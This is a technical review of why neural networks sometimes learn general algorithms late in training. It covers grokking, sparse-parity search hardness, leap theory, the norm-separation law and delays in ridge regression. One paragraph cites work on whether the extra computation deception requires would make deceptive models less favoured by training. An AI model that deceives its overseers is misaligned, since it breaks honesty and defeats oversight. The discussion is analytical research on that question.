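# Delayed discovery of algorithms in neural network training: hard search or a preference for cheap computation?

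## What delayed discovery is, and how it might be explained

Delayed discovery is the late, often abrupt appearance of a general algorithm in a neural network that has gone through most of its training without one. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, by gradient descent. Each step computes the error on some examples (the loss) and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. On many tasks the loss falls smoothly, but on others it barely changes for thousands of steps and then drops. This delay may occur because the algorithm is hard to find, or because training favours solutions that need less computation and the network learns the algorithm only after those fail. Other causes are possible, and they have different consequences for what a network will learn if training continues.

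*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple case of delayed discovery. The inputs are random strings of 50 bits, and the label records whether an even or an odd number of bits are set at three particular positions. Nothing in the data marks which three they are. The general task, with k relevant bits out of n, is called sparse parity. Every training step uses fresh examples, so memorizing old ones doesn't help. For most of the run, the network does no better than chance. Then, over a comparatively short stretch, its error falls to zero, and from then on it labels new strings correctly.

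### Terms

The flat part of such a curve is a plateau, a long stretch of training in which the loss or the test accuracy (accuracy on examples held out of training) barely changes. Researchers choose how flat and how long the stretch must be. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) counts a plateau when, for at least 50 steps, the smoothed loss stays within 3% of the loss of a constant guess and accuracy is no more than five percentage points above the share of the most common class. A different threshold would give a different duration, so delays from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

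A network's weights can move steadily toward the solution while its loss and accuracy stay flat, which is called hidden progress. A progress measure is a number computed from the network's internals that rises before performance does. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports one for small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It measures how far the model's attention has moved toward the right parts of the input, and it rose gradually before the loss fell.

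Grokking is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy is nearly perfect, which makes it a narrower term than "plateau". Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, where they trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The 50-bit run above is not grokking, because it used fresh examples at every step and so had no fixed training set to fit first. An explanation of one kind of delay may not apply to the other.

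A general algorithm is a learned procedure that computes the true function on inputs not seen in training. Before a network has one, it sometimes has nothing useful, as in the parity run. Often it has a heuristic, a learned rule that does well on many training inputs without computing the true function. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, found an example in the division task: early in training the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifts test accuracy above chance. The network may instead have a memorising solution, which stores the training answers and fails on new inputs.

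General algorithms for the same task can differ in how many sequential steps they need. A sequential solution for the parity of a string of T bits goes through the string bit by bit. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the depth grows with T, and a transformer that worked this way would use one layer per step. A parallel shortcut uses far fewer layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) requires a shortcut's depth to grow more slowly than T. One shortcut combines neighbouring bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finishes in about log₂ T rounds. Another adds up all the ones at once and checks whether the total is even, which takes a single transformer layer. Unlike heuristics, these shortcuts are exact for every input of the given length.

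### What "cheap" can mean

In the theory of prediction, a speed prior is a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings that no fast program can produce. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) gives a more formal definition. Writers on neural networks use the term more loosely for any tendency, built in or imposed, to select solutions that use less computation. They usually measure computation by the number of steps a serial machine takes (on average or in the worst case), the number of gates in a circuit, or the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

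These measures can rank the same solutions differently. For the parity of 1,024 bits, a chain of two-input gates that takes in one bit at a time has 1,023 gates and a depth of 1,023. Arranging the gates like a knockout tournament still takes 1,023 of them but reduces the depth to 10. A prior on the number of gates gives the two arrangements equal weight, while a prior on depth strongly favours the tournament. A table listing the answer to every possible string fits into a few layers of a network, but the layers must be absurdly wide because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ strings. So "training prefers cheap computation" is a single hypothesis only once someone specifies which measure they mean.

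For a standard transformer there is a further difficulty: the actual cost of running it does not depend on what it has learned. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the operations needed to process one token (a word or piece of a word) at roughly

2N + 2 · n_layer · n_ctx · d_model,

where N is the number of weights outside the embeddings, n_layer the number of layers, n_ctx the length of the context and d_model the width of the network's internal vectors. *CWM* (2025) derives the cost of training in the same manner, from layer sizes and sequence length alone. Neither formula has a term for the algorithm. A network that has memorised its training set and a network that does the arithmetic carry out the same number of multiplications. Some architectures do let tokens skip blocks, but *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) points out that even there a capacity chosen in advance generally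 sets the total, whatever route each token takes. The real exception is a model that writes out its reasoning, since it can write more or less of it.

Gradient descent therefore cannot reduce the amount of computation in a single pass, so "cheap" can only mean that fewer layers contribute to the answer (effective depth) or that fewer neurons and attention heads are active in producing it. Both are hard to define and measure. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines the depth of a trained network as the least depth of any reasonably small circuit that computes the same function. In principle, this definition could distinguish a shallow algorithm from a deep one in two networks with the same architecture. But finding the least depth is intractable, so the paper computes upper bounds from the architecture, such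 as 11,662 for the largest Gemma 3 model at its maximum input length. These bounds don't depend on the weights. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) likewise counts a computation as shallow if some admissible circuit for its function is shallow, and the circuit's gates may compute any function of two 32-bit values.

Empirical measures can be computed, but they are rough. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining existing ones. For a 64-layer Qwen model on a commonsense test, three criteria put that layer at 43, 60 and 61. On competition mathematics the figures were 46, 59 and 60, so the model did not use noticeably more layers on the harder problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*,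 had already found that skipping layers in the second half of a model affects later computation much less than skipping earlier ones. These results don't show whether the unused depth reflects a preference for shallow computation or the difficulty of finding deep compositions by gradient descent.

Weight size is also different from the amount of computation, but people often confuse the two because they describe both small-weight and low-compute solutions as "simple". In a three-layer network with ReLU units (which pass positive values and zero out the rest) and no bias terms, halving every weight shrinks the output to an eighth but doesn't change the number of operations.

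### Four explanations

On the search-difficulty explanation, the algorithm appears late because gradient descent needs many steps to find it. In sparse parity with 50 bits, for example, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions, and a wrong set, even one with two of its three positions right, predicts the label no better than chance. Doubling the length of the string multiplies the number of possible sets by about eight. If this explanation is right, the delay should grow as the search space gets larger and the signal in it gets weaker. The explanation doesn't require the search to be blind, and Barak and colleagues argue that it isn't.

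Compute preference is the explanation that training favours solutions needing less computation, even when others are within reach. *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates two versions of this idea when discussing whether the extra reasoning that deception requires would count against deceptive models. The extra computation might lower performance on the task, in which case ordinary training pressure disfavours it, or training might favour fast solutions regardless of how well they perform. In a transformer with a fixed amount of computation per pass, the extra computation would have to lower performance by using layers that the task also needs. Both versions can explain why a heuristic comes first, but not why the algorithm ever replaces it. The replacement also requires that the heuristic make mistakes that training penalises, or that it turn out to need more computation than the algorithm.

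Norm preference is a tendency to favour solutions that fit the data with smaller weights. Its usual source is weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step. In the version of Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, the network memorises quickly but needs large weights to do so. The general algorithm produces equally confident answers from smaller ones, and weight decay gradually shifts the balance toward it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns this into a rate. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, so the delay should scale as

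log(V_mem / V_post) / (ηλ),

with V_mem and V_post the squared size of the weights when the network has memorised and when it has generalised. At Power and colleagues' usual settings (η = 0.001, λ = 1), decay acting alone halves the weights in about 690 steps; with λ at 0.1 it takes ten times as long. No search enters into this, and Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that such delays occur even in a linear model. Two cautions apply. Power and colleagues produced their million-step run with no weight decay at all, so decay cannot be the whole explanation. And where there is no gap in norm the account predicts no grokking, which is what *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports for a sparse-parity network whose training and test accuracy reached 99% together. That leaves any plateau before the joint rise for something else to explain.

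The last possible explanation is lack of incentive. The heuristic already fits the training data, so little gradient remains for learning anything else. Under the usual loss for a yes-or-no question, the gradient from each example is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.5 at chance and 0.01 once the network is 99% sure of the right answer. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with points on a plane. When the data were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone separated the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned to use it and ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this, but a penalty on overconfident outputs did. Lack of incentive explains little about the 50-bit run, because for most of training the network has found nothing that fits the data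 and the gradient from every example stays near full strength.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the delay. A hint is anything that makes the algorithm easier to find, such as starting weights close to ones that implement it, or extra labels for intermediate results.

| Explanation | How the delay scales | Does a hint remove it? | Does the algorithm stay once found? | Does the heuristic or memorising solution return when conditions change? |
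|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search difficulty | With the number of candidates and the weakness of the signal (for parity, with n and k) | Yes | Yes, while it fits the data | No |
| Compute preference | With the extra depth or active parts the algorithm needs | No, or only for a time | Only where the heuristic loses accuracy | Yes, once the data no longer penalise the heuristic |
| Norm preference | With the log of the norm gap, and inversely with learning rate times weight decay | Yes, if it leads straight to the small-weight solution | Yes, while it needs the smaller weights | Yes, for example when a smaller training set makes memorising cheap in norm |
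| Lack of incentive | With how rarely the heuristic errs on the training data | Only if it comes before the heuristic has fitted the data, or adds a gradient of its own | Usually, since little gradient remains to remove it | No, since nothing pulls the network back |

If a hint works, that counts against compute preference, but it does not distinguish search difficulty from norm preference. Changing the weight decay or shrinking the training set is a better way to tell those two apart. There are also candidates beyond these four. Xu and colleagues' survey of the grokking literature lists, among others, instabilities in adaptive optimisers and a shift from nearly fixed internal features to learned ones.

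Both explanations can also be true at once, and the more careful accounts of grokking combine them. Davies and colleagues model how fast a network learns a pattern separately from whether training favours that pattern in the end. Varma and colleagues also need both factors. In a small simulation, they represented the memorising and general solutions as fixed lookup tables and let gradient descent set only how strongly each one counted. When the general solution was slower to learn but needed a smaller weight norm, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed a larger norm than the memorising solution, test loss never fell. When the two solutions grew at equal speed, the delay disappeared, although the preference for small weights remained. Because both factors were built into the simulation, it shows only that they are sufficient to produce grokking. But it does mean that a long delay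 can occur alongside a preference for small weights and still depend on slow learning.

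## Why gradient descent takes long to find a parity: the proofs

Slow learning is easiest to analyse when only one function fits the data, and sparse parity is the standard example. In the (n, k)-parity problem, the label is the parity of k of the n input bits. Writing a set bit as −1 and an unset bit as +1 simplifies the algebra, because the label is then the product of the k relevant bits.

The product form shows why a nearly right guess does no better than chance. Suppose the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the learner guesses x₁, x₂ and x₄. In the product of the guess and the label, x₁ and x₂ each appear twice and cancel, which leaves x₃x₄. That is +1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half, so the guess agrees with the label 50% of the time. A guess with all three positions wrong also scores 50%. Accuracy therefore stays at 50% until every position is right, so the learner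 can't use it to improve a guess one position at a time.

### Few examples, many queries

Very few examples are needed to identify the correct subset. Choosing among the 19,600 candidate subsets for n = 50 and k = 3 takes only about 14 bits of information, and each label can supply up to one bit. A wrong subset matches each new label with probability one half, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong subsets that match every label is about 0.02. In general, about k log n examples are enough for a learner that can check every subset.

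The cost appears once the learner can see only noisy averages. In the statistical query model, which goes back to the computer scientist Michael Kearns, the learner never handles a single example. It names a function of input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution with an error of up to τ. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so any one function can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² of them. For all the remaining candidates the answer can be the same as for random labels, and the query has ruled out at most 1/τ² subsets. The number of queries T must therefore satisfy

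T / τ² ≥ c · n^k

for some constant c that depends on k. In the 50-bit example, a tolerance of 0.1 eliminates at most 100 candidates per query, so the learner may need 196 queries. A tolerance of 0.01 would in principle allow two. But averaging real examples to an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 10,000 of them, so greater precision mostly moves the cost from queries to examples.

Gradient descent is close to a learner of this kind, since a gradient is an average over examples and a batch gives a noisy estimate of it. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) gives the corresponding bound for a single coordinate of the exact gradient, at any setting of the weights. If the network's derivatives are scaled to at most one, the squared size of the part that depends on the relevant subset, averaged over all possible subsets, is at most one over the number of subsets. For 50 bits and k =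 3 there are 19,600 subsets, so that part is no larger than 1/140 in a typical coordinate. Individual examples contribute noise of order one, so detecting a signal of that size takes around 140² = 19,600 examples.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems, can still find a parity quickly. With bits written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2. The 50 unknowns indicate whether each position is relevant. Solving m such equations in d unknowns takes about md² operations, the figure that *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses. For 60 examples and 50 unknowns, that is roughly 150,000 operations. The method works just as well for k = 25, where there are more than 10¹⁴ possible subsets.

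Gaussian elimination can't handle noise, because a single wrong label spoils every equation that the algorithm combines it with. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for noisy parity with an unrestricted number of relevant bits, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still relies on the hardness assumption that none exists. The problem is easier when the number of relevant bits, k, is small, as *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) points out. For any fixed k, even trying every subset of k bits takes polynomial time, but how large the exponent has to be is still an open question.

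So parities are hard for a particular class of learners, and whether a learner belongs to that class depends partly on how precise its gradients are. Barak and colleagues cite a result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if the gradients are accurate enough and the architecture is specially designed. The lower bound applies to ordinary networks trained with ordinary batches.

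### The signal in the first gradient

A lower bound explains why learning a parity can't be fast, but not how gradient descent succeeds at all when every wrong guess scores the same. Barak and colleagues explained how it succeeds by calculating the first gradient of a single neuron.

The neuron is a ReLU unit whose n weights all start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output. The gradient for weight i is then the average over all strings of

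−(label) · xᵢ · [x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The label is the product of the relevant bits. If position i is relevant, xᵢ cancels its own copy in the label and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, xᵢ joins the product, which then has k + 1 bits. The gradient therefore measures how strongly the bracketed step function correlates with a parity of k − 1 bits in the first case and of k + 1 bits in the second. These correlations are the function's Fourier coefficients of order k − 1 and k + 1. If the lower-order ones are larger in absolute value, by a margin that the authors call the Fourier gap, the gradient distinguishes relevant weights from irrelevant ones.

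For odd n, the step function is (1 + majority)/2, where majority is +1 or −1, whichever value most of the bits have. Suppose n = 5 and k = 2. The order-1 coefficient is the average of majority times x₁. When the other four bits are not evenly split, x₁ can't affect the majority, so the products for x₁ = +1 and x₁ = −1 cancel. The four bits split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, and then the majority equals x₁, so the coefficient is 6/16, or 3/8. The closed formula gives −1/8 for the order-3 coefficient. Halving both coefficients and reversing their signs gives a gradient of −3/16 on the two relevant weights and +1/16 on the other three. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the others by a third as much.

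In general the two coefficients differ in size by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1). This ratio grows with the length of the string, but the coefficients themselves shrink. For n = 51 and k = 4, the ratio is nearly 16 and the coefficients are about 0.0023 and 0.00015. Barak and colleagues prove that the gap between them is at least 0.03 · (n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2). Estimating an average to within γ takes about 1/γ² examples, so the number needed to detect the gap grows like n^(k−1). For 51 bits with four relevant ones, it is on the order of a million. When the gradient is estimated that accurately, its k largest entries are exactly the relevant positions, although the neuron can't represent the parity and its output still doesn't predict it.

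The gradient guides this search. Each example pushes the relevant weights slightly in a consistent direction, while noise pushes them at random. The consistent part grows in proportion to the number of examples and the random part only with the square root of that number, so the consistent part eventually becomes larger. This is true whether the examples come in many small batches or one large one.

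The calculation does not cover odd k, because majority has no Fourier coefficients of even order and the gradient of this neuron is then zero for every weight. This excludes the run with three relevant bits out of 50. Barak and colleagues measured adequate gaps for other starting weights, but they describe proving the necessary bounds as an open problem.

Their proof for an ordinary two-layer network requires an even k, an odd n and a carefully chosen initialization. The first-layer weights are random signs, and the neurons come in pairs with opposite output weights, so the network initially outputs zero. The first step uses a batch of about n^k examples and enough weight decay to erase the initial weights. This leaves the first layer with a rescaled copy of the gradient, whose weights are near 1/(2k) at the relevant positions and near zero elsewhere. Training then freezes that layer and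 adjusts only the output weights, which is a convex problem and so has no bad local minima. The network can reach any desired loss ε with a width of roughly k · 2^k, up to a logarithmic factor.

That width does not grow with n, so the first layer has to learn which inputs matter. If the network kept its random initial features and only reweighted them, the number of features or the size of the output weights would have to grow with the number of subsets.

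The theorem explains a plateau only indirectly, though, because the whole search takes place inside one enormous step, whereas a real run takes thousands of small ones. The constants are also far from those used in practice. Even for k = 2, the proof needs strings of more than 32,000 bits, while the same authors' experiments succeeded with 30 or fewer.

### Why the loss stays flat

To study the shape of the curve, Barak and colleagues use an idealised architecture. They divide the n inputs into k blocks of size n′ = n/k, with one relevant bit in each block. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and outputs the product of the k sums. With the same loss as before, the exact gradient is zero for the weight on each irrelevant bit. For the weight on a relevant bit, the gradient is, up to sign, the product of the weights on the relevant bits in the other blocks.

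If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal to each other, and in continuous time their common value w obeys

dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 4 the solution is w = 1/√(1 − 2t). The weight w grows slowly at first, because each weight's growth depends on the other three, and reaches infinity at t = 1/2. When w reaches a value b, a fraction 1 − 1/b² of that time has passed.

The accuracy depends on how w compares with the noise from the irrelevant bits. In a block of 100 inputs, the 99 irrelevant bits still have weight 1, and their sum is typically about 10 in size. Until w is comparable to that, the sign of a block's sum is a poor predictor of the relevant bit, and the product of four such signs predicts the label barely better than chance. Setting b = 10 gives 1 − 1/100, so accuracy stays near chance for about 99% of the training time. This estimate ignores constants; in a more careful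 calculation, the error falls below 49% at about w = 5, which is 96% of the way through training.

The general theorem shows that, for k ≥ 3, the share of time that remains once the error has dropped below 49% is at most of order (n′)^(1−k/2). With blocks of 100, that is about a tenth for k = 3 and a ten-thousandth for k = 6, again ignoring constants. The theorem also requires the product of the initial relevant weights to be positive, which happens half the time with random signs. In the other half, the equation runs in reverse, so the relevant weights shrink toward zero and the network never learns.

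The gradient here is exact and points only at the relevant weights from the start, so training doesn't involve testing wrong subsets. The error plateaus because the growth of these weights is self-reinforcing and because accuracy improves only when all k of them are large together.

Noise makes the absolute time long. With exact gradients and k = 4, the whole process finishes at t = 1/2, whatever the block size. With one example at a time, the gradient on a relevant weight contains the product of the other three blocks' sums, each of size around 10, so the noise is around 1,000 while the signal is 1. Averaging out the noise takes about a million examples, or (n′)^(k−1). Barak and colleagues prove convergence in this setting for any batch size, for the same half of initialisations and with a step size that adapts to the current weights. Their bound on the number of steps grows like (3n′ −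 2)^(2k−1), or about 2 × 10¹⁷ for these values. This bound shows that the time is polynomial in n when k is fixed, but it is not an estimate of how long training actually takes.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (September 2026) finds similar flatness for the parity of all n bits in another architecture, a network of small tensors arranged as a binary tree. Among solutions of minimal norm, there are no local minima that would trap training, so a downhill path always exists. But from a point at which the network has learned half the parity, the loss along every such path falls at best as the (n/2)th power of the distance travelled. For 20 bits, a move of length 0.1 would lower the loss by roughly 10⁻¹⁰. A long delay therefore doesn't require a rival solution that holds the network back.

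### What sets the length of the search

Real targets are rarely pure parities, and most of the later theory concerns how much easier the search gets when part of the answer is useful by itself. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced a measure called the leap. Write the target as a sum of products of bits, and add the products one by one in the most convenient order. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any single addition brings in. For

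z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇

the three products bring in one, two and four new variables, so the leap is 4.

They conjecture that a fully connected network which sees a fresh example at each step needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target of leap L in d dimensions, and about d steps if L is 1. The reasoning is again the signal-to-noise argument, since the network has to detect a correlation of size d^(−(L−1)/2) to align with L new coordinates at once. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total work for L ≥ 2 grows like d^L. Doubling the string length in a three-bit parity would therefore take about four times as many steps and eight times as much work, in line with the eightfold growth in the number of subsets.

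The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ and the "staircase" z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ depend on the same four bits, and a learner with unlimited computing power would need a similar number of examples for either. But the product has leap 4 and the staircase has leap 1. With d = 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the product takes a million steps and the staircase takes a hundred. Adding only z₁z₂ to the product lowers the leap to 2 and the time to about d steps.

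The staircase takes more computation than the four-bit product, if anything, since that product is one of its terms. A preference for functions that need little computation therefore doesn't explain why the network learns the staircase ten thousand times sooner. Search difficulty does, because each term of the staircase guides the search to the next variable.

The theory also predicts several plateaus in a single run. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on 100-bit strings, with a target made of four nested products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The error fell in stages. The network took roughly d steps to learn the first product, about d³ for each of the next two and about d⁴ for the last, consistent with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Between the drops, the network sits near a saddle, a point where the gradient is almost zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

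The upper bound is proved for two-layer networks with smooth activations and Gaussian inputs, for a restricted family of targets, with the layers trained one after the other and some extra control of the weights. The successive plateaus are proved only where the leaps get larger during training. There are matching lower bounds for noisy gradient descent. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still describes the d^(k−1) lower bound for parities in general fully connected networks as a conjecture, with proofs under specific assumptions. It also uses the fact that revealing one relevant bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one.

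Researchers have also studied whether the delay comes from the task or from the way the learner uses the labels. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) studies labels that depend on one hidden direction in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. Hermite polynomials have the same role here as parities have for bits. The information exponent l is the lowest degree at which such a polynomial correlates with the label, and online gradient descent needs about d^(l−1) examples (about d if l is 1).

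But with squared loss, the label appears in the gradient only multiplied by a function of the input. A learner that may transform the label first can sometimes do much better. The generative exponent k\* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation can achieve. Damian and colleagues prove that efficient statistical-query algorithms need about d^(k\*/2) examples, and give an algorithm that succeeds with that many (both figures become d when k\* is below 2). Suppose the label is the hidden coordinate times independent Gaussian noise. The label then averages zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite and correlating the label with functions of the input never reveals the direction. Squaring the labels lowers the exponent to 2, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

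Transforming the label doesn't help with parity, because the label has only two values and any transformation just shifts and rescales it. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extend the two exponents to several hidden directions and show that both equal r for a Gaussian version of r-bit parity. About d^(r/2) examples are then sufficient, and also necessary for any method that amounts to evaluating low-degree polynomials of the data. For four relevant directions and d = 100, that is 10,000 examples, compared with the million that online gradient descent would use. The staircase version, by contrast, has exponent 1.

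Part of the delay therefore comes from the training method. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples would close much of the gap by bringing the number down to about d^(L/2). Changing the update rule can also help. The result in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) is for a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a modified optimiser typically generalises on sparse parity after only a few passes through the data. Learning can speed up in these ways even if the network's representation of the answer requires no less computation.

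The generative exponent is too coarse in some cases. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) separates targets that all have exponent 2 but differ in whether an efficient algorithm can still learn them under heavy noise. In networks with many hidden directions, the directions not yet learned act as noise for the rest.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows how a wide network can find a parity without a very precise gradient. Its construction contains a small subnetwork for every set of k − 1 positions. For 50 bits and k = 3, there are 1,225 such pairs, and at three hidden units each the network has 3,675. The gradient of a pair's subnetwork with respect to a third position is large only if that position completes the relevant set, so one gradient, accurate to within a constant that depends on k, identifies the parity.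 A single neuron is enough if the gradient is precise enough to reveal the Fourier gap. The wide network amounts to a parallel search over every set of k − 1 positions, which requires more hidden units instead of a more precise gradient.

### One function to find

In all of these parity results, only one function fits the data, so a preference for low computation or small weights would have no second solution to favour. The proofs show that search difficulty alone can cause a long delay, but they don't cover cases where several solutions fit the data and such a preference could matter.

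The proofs also don't show whether a deep network would learn to compute the parity sequentially or by a parallel shortcut, because the two-layer and product networks in the theorems have a fixed shape and so can't be used to compare solutions of different depths.

The hardness also depends on the bits being unbiased. Suppose each bit is independently +1 with probability 75% and −1 otherwise, so that its average is 0.5. In a three-bit parity, the product of a relevant bit and the label then averages 0.25, while the product of an irrelevant bit and the label averages only 0.0625. With 50 bits, around a thousand examples would be enough to tell the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones by counting. Language and images have many such uneven statistics, so a lower bound for uniform bits doesn't automatically apply to them.

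When the training set is fixed, a large enough network can memorise the labels before it identifies the relevant positions. Bounds that assume fresh examples don't determine how long the network will then take to leave the memorised solution.

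## Proofs that generalisation can arrive late without a hard search

A model that first memorises a fixed training set can generalise late even when no hard search is needed. Xu and colleagues proved this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. The problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the features are fixed in advance, so the model doesn't have to discover hidden combinations of inputs. The model still fits the training data early and predicts new data well only much later.

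### Weights that the training data leave free

A model with two weights, a and b, can show the mechanism. Suppose there is one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and the label 0. The prediction is a + b, so the example constrains the sum of the weights but not their difference. If training starts at a = 3 and b = 1, gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they are close to 1 and −1, where the model fits the example. But if the true function is zero everywhere, the model's prediction for the new input (1, 0) is wrong by about 1. The training loss has no gradient that would correct this error, so only weight decay shrinks the difference between the weights.

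With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.01, each step multiplies the sum by 0.799 and the difference by 0.999. The sum falls a hundredfold in 21 steps, while the difference takes about 4,600.

The general proof has the same structure. With n examples and m features, where m is larger than n, the gradient from each example is a multiple of that example's feature vector. The data can therefore move the weights only within the space that these n vectors span. The remaining component, θ⊥, obeys

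θ⊥(t + 1) = (1 − ηλ) · θ⊥(t).

At a rate ηλ of 0.001, this component takes ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600 steps, to shrink a hundredfold, whatever the data are. It is perpendicular to every training example, so it doesn't affect the training predictions or the training loss as it shrinks, but it adds error on new inputs. The component inside the span converges at a rate that depends mainly on the data and can be hundreds of times faster.

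For random Gaussian features and a true weight vector of length 1, Xu and colleagues show that the test loss stays above ε until at least step

ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mε)] / (2.02 ηλ),

where ν² is the variance of the initial weights. In their standard experiment (100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, ν² = 1, ε = 0.01), this comes to about 12,000 steps. The corresponding upper bound for fitting the training data is about 1,500. Dividing λ by ten multiplies the first figure by ten and leaves the second unchanged. The measured times followed these trends, and so, qualitatively, did those of a two-layer ReLU network trained to output zero.

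The model eventually generalises because gradient descent converges to a solution whose norm is no larger than that of the true weight vector, and linear models with small norms generalise if there are enough examples for that norm. The theorem also requires large random initial weights. If all weights started at zero, θ⊥ would be zero from the beginning and this delay would disappear. Training therefore spends most of the delay removing random values left by the initialisation.

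The test loss in this model falls smoothly. Xu and colleagues reproduce the familiar plateau by counting a prediction as correct only if its squared error is below a threshold. In the two-weight example with a threshold of 0.01, the prediction for (1, 0) counts as wrong for about 2,300 steps and then as correct, although its error shrinks by 0.1% at every step.

### The norm-separation law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* extends this reasoning to transformers that learn modular arithmetic. The derivation of its formula, which divides the log of the norm ratio by ηλ, assumes that once the network has memorised, its output is nearly linear in its weights and the training loss has no gradient left. It also assumes that the optimiser reaches a memorising solution with large weights. In the paper's experiments at λ = 1, plain gradient descent did not memorise, because weight decay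 shrank the weights almost to zero before the network had fitted anything. AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, did memorise.

The evidence comes from 293 training runs. Regressions of the time to generalise on 1/λ and 1/η gave R² values of 0.97 and 0.92, and across seven moduli the delay correlated at 0.91 with the formula's prediction. But the time to generalise was only loosely proportional to 1/λ and 1/η. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 lengthened it sixfold instead of tenfold, and cutting the learning rate η by a factor of 20 lengthened it about 120-fold. No run generalised within 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01 or below, or at λ = 5. The formula's predictions from measurements taken around the time of memorisation were off by 35% on average and too long in 57 of 60 runs.

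The correlation with the norm ratio also follows partly from arithmetic. If the norm shrinks exponentially until the network generalises, the time elapsed is roughly the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the rate of shrinkage, whatever caused the generalisation. The fit therefore doesn't establish that the shrinking norm is the cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship as still unclear, and experiments that fix the norm study it more directly.

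### From fixed features to learned ones

An earlier paper, *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), proposed that grokking is delayed because the network first fits the training data with the features its random initial weights provide, and only later learns better ones. The first phase is "lazy" training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model built on those initial features. The second is "rich" training, in which the features themselves change.

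They expect a delay when three conditions all hold: the initial features suit the task poorly, the network starts in the lazy regime, and the training set is large enough to make generalisation possible but small enough for the network to fit without generalising. They also report evidence from handwritten digits and one-layer transformers. If this is right, a different starting point should remove the delay. *Position* (2025) lists ways to do that, such as smaller initial weights or larger target values, and describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

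Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues made the idea more rigorous in 2024 by proving that large initial weights and small weight decay can produce a sharp transition between an early solution based on nearly fixed features and a later one biased toward a small norm or a large margin. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads toward the rich one. But as Xu and colleagues point out, Lyu's theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point satisfying first-order optimality conditions, which need not be the best solution or one that generalises. There is still no complete proof of grokking through a lazy-to-rich transition.

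Ridge regression can generalise late even though its features never change, so a delay doesn't require a transition out of the lazy regime. When a network does make that transition, we still can't tell from that whether the delay came from a hard search or a preference for low-norm solutions. Learning the new features may be quick once it begins, in which case most of the delay is the time spent leaving the lazy regime, or it may be as slow as finding the relevant bits of a parity.

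### Delays without weight decay

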